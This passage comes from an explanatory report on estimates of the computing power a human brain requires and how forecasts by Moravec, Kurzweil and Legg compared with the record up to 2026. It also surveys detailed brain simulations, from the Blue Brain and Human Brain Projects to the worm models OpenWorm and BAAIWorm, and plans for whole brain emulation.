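The fourth step is also doubtful. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would give 10¹², a hundred times less. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reviewed such estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He found that the brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina by those ratios gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

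The retina also does things beyond detecting edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing of the cells that feed the optic nerve, and Carlsmith estimated that imitating a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He gave these numbers little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

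### Counting synapses

The more common method is to count the brain's connections and multiply by how often each is active and how much arithmetic each event requires. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, did it in one line:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Carlsmith used ranges:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second

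10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals × 1 to 100 operations per arrival = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Kurzweil assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second, while Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires at most about once a second. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power still falls within Carlsmith's range, partly because Kurzweil assumed fewer connections per neuron.

A model must also work out whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million operations per neuron per second for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He guessed that learning would fit within the same range, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling would add little. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

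The brain's energy use puts a rough upper limit on its computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that each operation erases at least one bit, and Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive.

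These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only existing bridge across the river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### The effect of detail

Carlsmith asked only how much computing it takes to match the brain's performance. A plan to copy the brain has to reproduce its workings too, so the computing it needs depends on how detailed the copy is. Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that amount for most of their eleven levels of detail. For each level they also worked out the earliest year in which $1 million would buy the necessary computer, using a fast trend based on supercomputer prices and a slow one based on ordinary computers.

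| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, fast trend | Earliest year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each piece of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
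| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The jump to the third row comes from multiplying the operations per neuron by the number of neurons and compartments. The least demanding spiking model that Sandberg and Bostrom list takes 5 operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take 1,200. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons in real time therefore takes 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with the first model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ with the second, not counting synapses. A detailed model also divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and solves the equations in each, which brings the total to about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

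Some of the published figures contain errors. In the full version of his study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) points out that the inputs for the spiking model multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix also gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the compartment model, apparently because they treated a per-millisecond figure as a per-second one. Neither error changes the forecast dates much, because they estimate that a tenfold error shifts a date by only about five years.

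The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, most participants expected the right level to lie between spiking neurons and small molecules, a range across which the required computing power varies by seven orders of magnitude. Henry Markram, who led the best-known attempt to simulate brain tissue, has quoted 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for one that tracks molecules.

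### From computing power to dates

Moravec assumed that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. In the late 1990s, performance at a given price seemed to be doubling every year, so he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. He thought machines would match the last human skills by about the late 2040s.

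Moravec did not expect the software to come from copying the brain. He argued that AI had stagnated because its researchers' computers ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, roughly the power of an insect's brain, and that programs had improved quickly once the computers did. In a discussion of the paper on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the median researcher's computer set the pace. If so, he reasoned, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up progress. Moravec maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". A handful of companies with enormous computers now lead the field, which makes Hanson's suggestion seem less absurd.

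Moravec also expected factories to train programs on large sets of data and then copy the results into millions of machines. The training would use supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer.

Kurzweil's forecast relied much more on studying the brain. In 2001 he called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" and said the most compelling way to get the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. He expected researchers to slice and scan frozen brains, and robots the size of blood cells to scan living ones from inside the capillaries by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that researchers would understand every brain region in detail within two decades and have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

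Kurzweil expected the software to be ready in time because brain science was growing exponentially too. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, he held that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. Critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding grows this fast. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never compared software progress with hardware progress in years, so even on his own premises it was unclear that the software would arrive on time.

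When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he stood by his forecast, answering that he had always said 2029.

### The dates against the record

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (Kurzweil) | 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed this in 2013 |
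| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second (Kurzweil) | 2020 | Missed by a factor of hundreds |
| A home computer reaches 10¹⁴ instructions a second (Moravec) | Before 2030 | Reached in 2025 for arithmetic, but not for memory |
| Scientists understand all brain regions in detail (Kurzweil) | 2025 | Missed |
| Computers can simulate an entire human brain (Kurzweil) | 2025 | Missed, though simplified simulations approach human scale |
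| Effective software models of human intelligence exist (Kurzweil) | Mid-2020s | Language models do much of what he wanted, but nobody derived them from a model of the brain |
| A computer passes the Turing test (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Passed in 2025 in Turing's five-minute form |

Computerwoche listed cheap computing in 2020 and whole-brain simulation in 2025 among Kurzweil's predictions. By Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 processor in 2020 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about a thousandth of the computing power Kurzweil had forecast. Gaming hardware provided more computing per dollar but still fell far short of the forecast.

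Moravec's forecast did better because he estimated that a brain needs less computing. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. But Moravec had also estimated that a brain stores about a byte in each of its 10¹⁴ synapses, and he expected computers to have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. The card has 32 gigabytes, roughly a three-thousandth of his figure. Processing speed has grown faster than memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors, not raw speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

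The largest error was about brain science. If the capacity to record from brains had doubled every year, it would have grown about 130,000-fold between 2008 and 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate of neural recordings grew about a hundredfold, doubling every two and a half years. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The MIT Alumni Association reported Kurzweil's forecast that we would finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2029. That date has not arrived, but nothing in the record suggests that scientists are close.

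Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was, if anything, too late, because programs passed Turing's five-minute version four years earlier, in 2025. Those results do not settle his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, because the bet's rules are much stricter than Turing's. Each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours.

Kurzweil graded himself generously in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), counting 86 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers who later graded his predictions for 2019 judged more than half of them plainly false. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one grader said that Kurzweil's mistakes came mostly from expecting too much change in hardware and biology, and that he was generally much better on software. The table shows much the same pattern.

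### Legg's forecast and the accuracy of AI predictions

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, took the idea of exponential growth in computing from Kurzweil but disagreed with him about where the software would come from. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as his average estimate, with a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036. He was impressed by what neuroscientists knew about how brains learn from reward, but he doubted that research on the cortex would help AI much in the next five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within about ten years.

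Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the probability of "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional figure. It is too early to judge his forecast, but he was right about where the software would come from.

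Past predictions gave little reason to trust such dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from 257 statements about the future of AI. They found that experts' dates varied widely and resembled both non-experts' dates and those of predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictors put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

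By this measure Legg's forecast, made 19 years ahead, looks just like Simon's of 1965, which was made 20 years ahead and was wrong. That is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert chose it. But the study compares how far ahead people predict, so it can't show whether one forecaster had better reasons than another, and many of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012.

Other experts predicted later dates than Legg, and so far those dates look too late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. They also note that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

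### What the hardware forecasts got right

Machines began to do a wide range of human intellectual work in the 2020s, when cheap computers were reaching Moravec's figure and large ones had long passed Kurzweil's. The argument from computing power was therefore partly sound. One reason is that more computing power made it practical to train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had suggested this route in 2001, writing that engineers might train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then have them read all of the world's literature. He thought copying the brain was more promising.

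The relevant computer turned out to be the one that trains the system. Meta's Llama 3.1 does about two operations with each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers for every fragment of text it produces. At ten fragments a second, that is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Training took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which a computer running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have needed more than a thousand years to do. Moravec's factor of a thousand between the factory's computer and the robot's was far too small. The date when a $1,000 machine matches a brain had little to do with when AI companies could build such a model.

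Llama cannot do everything a person can, so the computing it needs to run does not confirm Carlsmith's estimate. The timing is also weak evidence, because a forecaster could be wrong about the brain's computing by a factor of a hundred and still name roughly the right decade. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, computing per dollar grows tenfold every four to six years, so the whole range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans only about 15 to 26 years.

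Testing an estimate of the computing needed to copy a brain would require running a model at the chosen level of detail and checking whether it does what the brain does. Computers can now run simplified networks nearly the size of a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers lack the measurements to set such a model's connections and cells correctly. If the model failed to think, nobody could tell whether the cause was too little computing or inadequate data.

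## Did simulating brain tissue in detail produce intelligence?

No detailed simulation of brain tissue has yet done anything intelligent. The best ones reproduce the electrical activity of a piece of cortex quite closely, and researchers have used them to predict how real tissue would behave in an experiment. But none can recognize an object or learn a skill, mostly because of how researchers build them.

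The Blue Brain Project took the method furthest. Markram founded it in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, and led it until it closed at the end of 2024. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented the project's best-known model, a column of rat cortex two millimetres tall and less than half a millimetre across.

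### Building a piece of rat cortex

The team studied the part of the cortex that handles touch from the hind legs in two-week-old rats. They kept thin slices of it alive, recorded from more than 14,000 neurons with electrodes, and stained the cells to make their branches visible. Only 2,052 cells stained well enough to sort by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of those into a computer in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 shapes. Slicing had cut off some branches, so they repaired these digitally. They then made extra digital cells by slightly varying the branch angles and lengths. Recordings from more than 3,900 cells showed 11 firing patterns, and combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron.

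To simulate a cell, software divides its branches into short compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage. Every compartment follows equations of a kind that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*ₛ*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*ₛ) − *g*ₚ*n*⁴(*V* − *E*ₚ) − *g*ₗ(*V* − *E*ₗ)

Here *V* is the voltage across the cell membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current that arrives from synapses and neighbouring compartments. The other three terms are the currents that sodium ions (s), potassium ions (p) and a general leak (l) carry through the membrane. Each *g* is the largest conductance that the current can have, and each *E* is the voltage at which it stops flowing. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the gates in the membrane's channels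 are open. Each changes with the voltage by a rule of the same form:

d*m*/d*t* = *α*(*V*)(1 − *m*) − *β*(*V*)*m*

Closed gates open at the rate *α*, and open gates close at the rate *β*.

Together the equations produce a spike. In the squid fibre at rest, *m* is about 0.053, so *m*³ is about 0.00015 and hardly any sodium gets in. If the voltage rises by 50 millivolts, *m* climbs above 0.9 and *m*³ above 0.75, about 5,000 times its resting value. Sodium rushes in, raising the voltage further and opening more gates. Within about a millisecond, *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

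Rat neurons have more kinds of ion channel than the squid nerve fibre, and nobody can measure how many of each kind are on every branch. The team's software therefore tried many combinations of channel amounts and kept those that made the simulated neurons fire as the recorded ones did.

The team then placed the cells. They counted about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in stained tissue, whereas earlier published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000. At that density, a column of 0.29 cubic millimetres contains about 31,000 neurons.

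Nobody had a map of the synapses in this tissue, so the team inferred them. Their software found about 638 million places where one cell's output fibre came close enough to another cell's branches to touch. Real neurons form synapses at only a small fraction of such places, so the software removed places until the number of synapses per connected pair of cells, and their spacing along the fibres, matched measurements. This left about 37 million synapses, or 6 per cent of the original places.

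Synapses also differ in strength. The model has 1,941 kinds of connection between cell types, and no one had measured the strength of the vast majority. The team used averages for broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. They drew each synapse's strength at random from a bell curve around the average.

### What the model reproduced

The team ran the model on a supercomputer and compared it with living tissue. A virtual slice of about 140,000 neurons produced slow bursts of activity about once a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium around the simulated neurons to roughly the level in a living animal, the neurons fired irregularly instead of in bursts. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. This is good evidence for the model, because the prediction came before the experiment.

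The team also stimulated the simulated fibres that carry touch signals into the cortex. At the calcium level used for tissue in a dish, activating just four fibres set off a wave that spread through all the simulated tissue. At the lower level, the response stayed local and grew with the number of active fibres.

Markram and colleagues say the model reproduced such results "without parameter tuning". That is true of the network as a whole, but they had adjusted some of its parts. When they used the connection strengths reported in earlier experiments, signals between pairs of simulated cells were too weak. They raised the strengths until the signals matched those between real cells, roughly tripling the strength of excitatory connections and doubling that of inhibitory ones.

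The model had nothing to recognize or decide, and its synapses could not learn over the long term. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* reports that the cells in a later version, which had about 212,000 neurons, still lacked most of their synapses because those come from parts of the brain outside the model. The researchers injected random noise into every cell to make up for the missing input.

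The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* describes the 2015 model as a digital copy that "behaves like a real part of the brain". This is a fair description if the real part is a slice of rat cortex in a dish, but neither the slice nor the model does anything intelligent.

### Markram's dates and "mission accomplished"

At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, by 2019, and that if it worked, he would send a hologram to TED to give a talk. In 2013 he said that a new European project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade, by 2023.

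In September 2023 the Blue Brain Project released a model of the rat's touch cortex with just over 4 million detailed neurons and 14 billion connections. It had about 130 times as many neurons as the 2015 model, but only about a twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain. If the models had kept growing at the same rate, they would have reached human size around 2040. Members of the team were still publishing the model's details after the project closed, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, January 2026) described its physiology.

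The Blue Brain Project nevertheless declared its mission accomplished. *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that this meant the project had overcome most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The mouse models represent an average mouse rather than any individual. They cover most brain regions in detail and simplify the less familiar ones.

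The claim is reasonable by this standard. The Blue Brain Project published its methods in about 300 papers and more than 18 million lines of code, and other groups have used its tools. But this standard applies to software for building models, and Markram had promised a working brain. Blue Brain started with a column of rat cortex, and by the end its stated aim was to simulate a mouse brain. Simulating a whole human brain had become a goal of the European project that grew out of Blue Brain.

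The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit foundation, has continued the work since 2025. It aims to study the brain and its diseases, and it offers online laboratories where researchers can build and run their own simulations.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2010 the Blue Brain team formed a consortium to apply for one of the European Union's new "flagship" grants for very large-scale research. The EU chose its proposal, the Human Brain Project, in January 2013, together with a project on the material graphene, and work began that October. A key objective was to reconstruct and simulate the whole human brain. The grant proposal said the project would build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities.

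The project's backers promised €1 billion. It received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article reprinted from *Nature*.

Neuroscientists doubted Markram's goal from the start, and in 2014 many protested publicly. Markram and the two other members of the executive committee had cut a large programme of cognitive neuroscience (the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide), and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists, and later several hundred, signed an open letter saying that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. Markram called the protest a dispute over money and said that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite under a single vision.

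Cutting cognitive neuroscience was an odd choice for a project that hoped to reproduce the brain's abilities, because the researchers would need it to test whether a simulation worked.

In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-man committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's control. A 27-member mediation committee told the project to choose goals it could reach in the time available, to bring cognitive neuroscience back, and to describe its mission accurately. In its later years the project concentrated on EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain data, maps, models and simulation software. In March 2023 the European Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but in January 2024 it granted the same sum to develop the platform until 2026.

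The project also produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, including six in the prefrontal cortex that nobody had identified before. It paid for two kinds of brain-like computer, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Its researchers built a detailed map, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory.

The Virtual Brain, the work that came closest to helping patients, used a much less detailed simulation than Markram's. It divides the brain into regions and gives each one a few equations for its average activity. The connections between regions are based on the patient's own scans. In a French trial with 356 epilepsy patients, doctors have been testing whether such models can help surgeons find where seizures start. The trial had not reported its results when an expert panel assessed the whole project in 2024.

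### Who was judging what

Five outside experts appointed by the European Commission, who had also taken part in earlier reviews of the Human Brain Project, judged it favourably. Their report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes the project's specific objective as building a shared infrastructure for collecting, analysing and modelling data about the brain. On those terms the project did well. It exceeded 9 of its 15 numerical targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS, and led to more than 3,000 publications and 12 start-up companies.

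The experts were less positive about cognition and AI. They write that the Virtual Brain models cannot yet represent processes such as cognition, and that the work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented and had little direct effect on its intended applications. They also note that the term "AI" does not appear in the original proposal, though its references to emulating the brain's computational capabilities come close.

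Critics judged the project by whether it had explained the brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who was a member of the project, told *Nature*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left after signing the letter, said ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough and had not. Timothy O'Leary at Cambridge, who was never part of the project, suspected that it might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", but he thought it had created lasting communities of scientists with common aims.

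Both judgements can be true, because a project can build a useful platform without explaining the brain. Neither the panel nor the critics suggest that the project simulated a human brain or produced a machine that thinks.

The panel's choice of standard favours the project, because the mediators had told the project to pick achievable goals and it then achieved many of them. Setting goals it could meet was sensible, but the Commission had chosen the project when simulating a human brain was still one of its main goals.

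### A mouse's cortex on a supercomputer

Larger simulations came after both projects had ended. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and several other Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex. It ran on 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes of Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to SciTechDaily, the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The title of the team's paper, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) cites, gives a figure of 9 million neurons.

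The method is similar to Blue Brain's. The team took cell types and connections between regions from the Allen Institute's databases and divided each neuron into many compartments. But estimates of the number of synapses still differ widely. In 2019 the Blue Brain Project used its own rules to generate connections for 10 million neurons of mouse cortex and got 88 billion synapses, more than three times as many as in the Fugaku model.

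The Fugaku team wanted to find out whether a computer could run a model this large and detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the result "a technical milestone", and his colleague Tadashi Yamazaki called it "only the first step". They hope researchers will use such models to study how seizures spread, how Alzheimer's disease damages networks, and how brain waves support attention. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest. The model has no eyes, whiskers or muscles, and its builders did not train it to do anything.

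With simpler neurons, researchers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each neuron is a single unit that adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. The team used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the strength of the connections between regions. They simulated a brain at rest, with and without epilepsy.

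| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Each neuron | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex column (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | Many compartments | Fired like a slice in a dish |
| Blue Brain, rat touch cortex (2023) | Over 4 million | Over 14 billion | Many compartments | Fired like living cortex, including after a touch to the whiskers |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Rested |
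| CerebroSim, human brain (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One simple unit | Rested, with and without epilepsy |

### Why a model can match tissue and do nothing

Researchers comparing a model with tissue mostly look at averages and patterns, such as how often cells fire, whether they fire together, and how far activity spreads. Many different sets of synapse strengths can produce the same averages, but what a brain can do depends on which particular synapses are strong.

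A very small network shows the difference. Suppose one unit receives signals from eight light sensors, four on the left and four on the right, and should fire only when a light comes on at the left. It works if its four left-hand connections have strength +1 and its four right-hand connections have strength −1. There are 70 ways to assign four +1s and four −1s to the sensors. All 70 have the same average and spread, but only one gives the right answer for every light.

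Development and experience set the strengths of synapses in a real brain. Markram and colleagues instead drew them at random from distributions with plausible averages, as did Feng and colleagues. To save memory, the CerebroSim software can discard synapses and regenerate them from a random seed whenever a neuron fires. This works because the synapses never change; if the network learned, the computer would have to store the new strengths.

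A model could in principle start with random synapse strengths and learn, as Turing imagined an infant's cortex doing, but it would need a rule for changing those strengths. In 2022 the Blue Brain Project published a rule for the main excitatory cells of the cortex that matched a range of laboratory results. Feng and colleagues left learning out of their model because they thought too little was known to set such rules for a whole brain.

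The model would also need something to learn from. A rat learns by moving its whiskers and legs, feeling what happens, and finding food or not. Random noise contains nothing comparable. Blue Brain's researchers understood this, and in 2015 they planned to put a model mouse brain in a simulated body. The Human Brain Project did connect brain models to robots, but these modelled particular functions, such as handling an object or controlling an arm. Pipa and colleagues judged that work linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour was still at an early stage.

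Even with a learning rule and a body, the model would be too slow. Pipa and colleagues report that a supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of a large network at the level of cells. At three minutes per second, a day of experience would take about six months to simulate, and a year would take 180 years.

In 2022 Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass at Graz University of Technology took a version of an Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 simplified neurons. They adjusted its synapses with the kind of training used for artificial neural networks. The model could then do five visual tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and noticing when a picture had changed. It coped with noisy images better than some standard networks, so the anatomy may have helped, but it could do the tasks only after being trained with a machine-learning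 method.

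## Can a brain be copied from its wiring?

Nobody has yet copied an animal's brain well enough to reproduce the animal's behaviour, even for a worm with 302 neurons. The best results come from the fruit fly, where a model built almost entirely from a map of the brain's wiring has correctly predicted what many individual neurons do.

The Blue Brain Project had to guess which of its cells connected and how strongly, because nobody had mapped the tissue. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom set out a plan for whole brain emulation, which would instead measure one particular brain and build a software copy of it.

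### The 2008 roadmap

The plan has three stages. First, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and scan them all. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the scans would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Software then translates the images into a database of cells and synapses, with an estimate of how each one behaves. Finally, a computer runs a model based on this database.

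The model also needs a body, because an animal's movements change what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a fairly crude body in a game-like environment would do at first. Building the model and its body doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

They also defined degrees of success. A complete scan, however detailed, does not count as an emulation. The most basic emulation shows the normal activity of a living brain, such as the slow waves of sleep. A better one can do everything a typical member of the species can do, including learning. A still better one keeps most of the original's memories and skills, so that someone who knew the scanned animal could recognize it.

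The main milestones, roughly in order, are:

1. Find out how much detail a model needs, and whether scans alone can reveal it.
2. Build an automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a simulation.
3. Emulate part of a nervous system, such as a retina.
4. Emulate a very simple animal, such as the worm *C. elegans*.
5. Emulate a snail or an insect that can learn, and check whether it remembers what the animal learned before the scan.
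6. Emulate a mouse or rat, then a larger mammal, then a human.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated only when enough computing power would become affordable, not when these milestones would be reached. From those estimates they concluded that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if a model of each neuron's electrical state is detailed enough. On their slower trend, this would require a computer costing about $1 billion, which would be powerful enough in 2049, whereas a $1 million computer would not be until 2068.

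The more specific date of 2064 comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a later paper by one of them (Sandberg, 2014). Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with its own dates for sufficient computing power, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. Emulation arrives in a scenario once all three are available. Half of the successful scenarios reached it before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Earlier versions of the paper, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059.

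These dates apply only if emulation is possible. The scenarios also assume that serious work on scanning starts within 30 years, and Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses.

### From tissue to model

Mapping a brain destroys it, so researchers must first record its activity while the animal is alive. They then fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People check the result, since a single mistake can join two cells or split one in two.

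Mapping a brain's wiring used to be very slow. For the original worm map, researchers spent 15 years tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, because microscopes are faster and AI does most of the tracing. At that price, a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would still cost $7 billion, and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

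An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. It cannot directly show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in a membrane, though these help determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the cell fires. Expansion microscopy may help. A polymer soaked into the tissue swells and enlarges it up to twenty times, so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins.

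Researchers must get the remaining properties by fitting the model to recordings, and no one has recorded a whole brain at the level of single spikes. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. They mostly track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and typically take between one and 30 readings a second, which is too slow to pick out individual spikes in many kinds of neuron.

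Even a perfect recording of neural activity might not show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, an experimenter has to activate one of them and watch what happens. Optogenetics allows this by giving neurons a gene that makes them respond to light. But these experiments have to be done while the animal is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that wiring and activity data from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

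### The worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. It is a composite of five worms, including a larva and a male. Later teams have mapped about ten individuals. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much that matters.

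The map shows which neurons connect but not the signals that pass between them. In most worm neurons, voltage probably rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes. The effect on the next cell depends on ion channels that researchers have rarely measured because the cells are so small, so modellers often have to use values from other species.

Signals also travel outside the synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the tissue and affect cells the neurons aren't directly connected to. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included any.

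OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version its volunteers describe, the neurons control the muscles but get no information back from the body, so the worm cannot respond to what it touches. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical source much as a real worm would. Its builders checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled calcium recordings.

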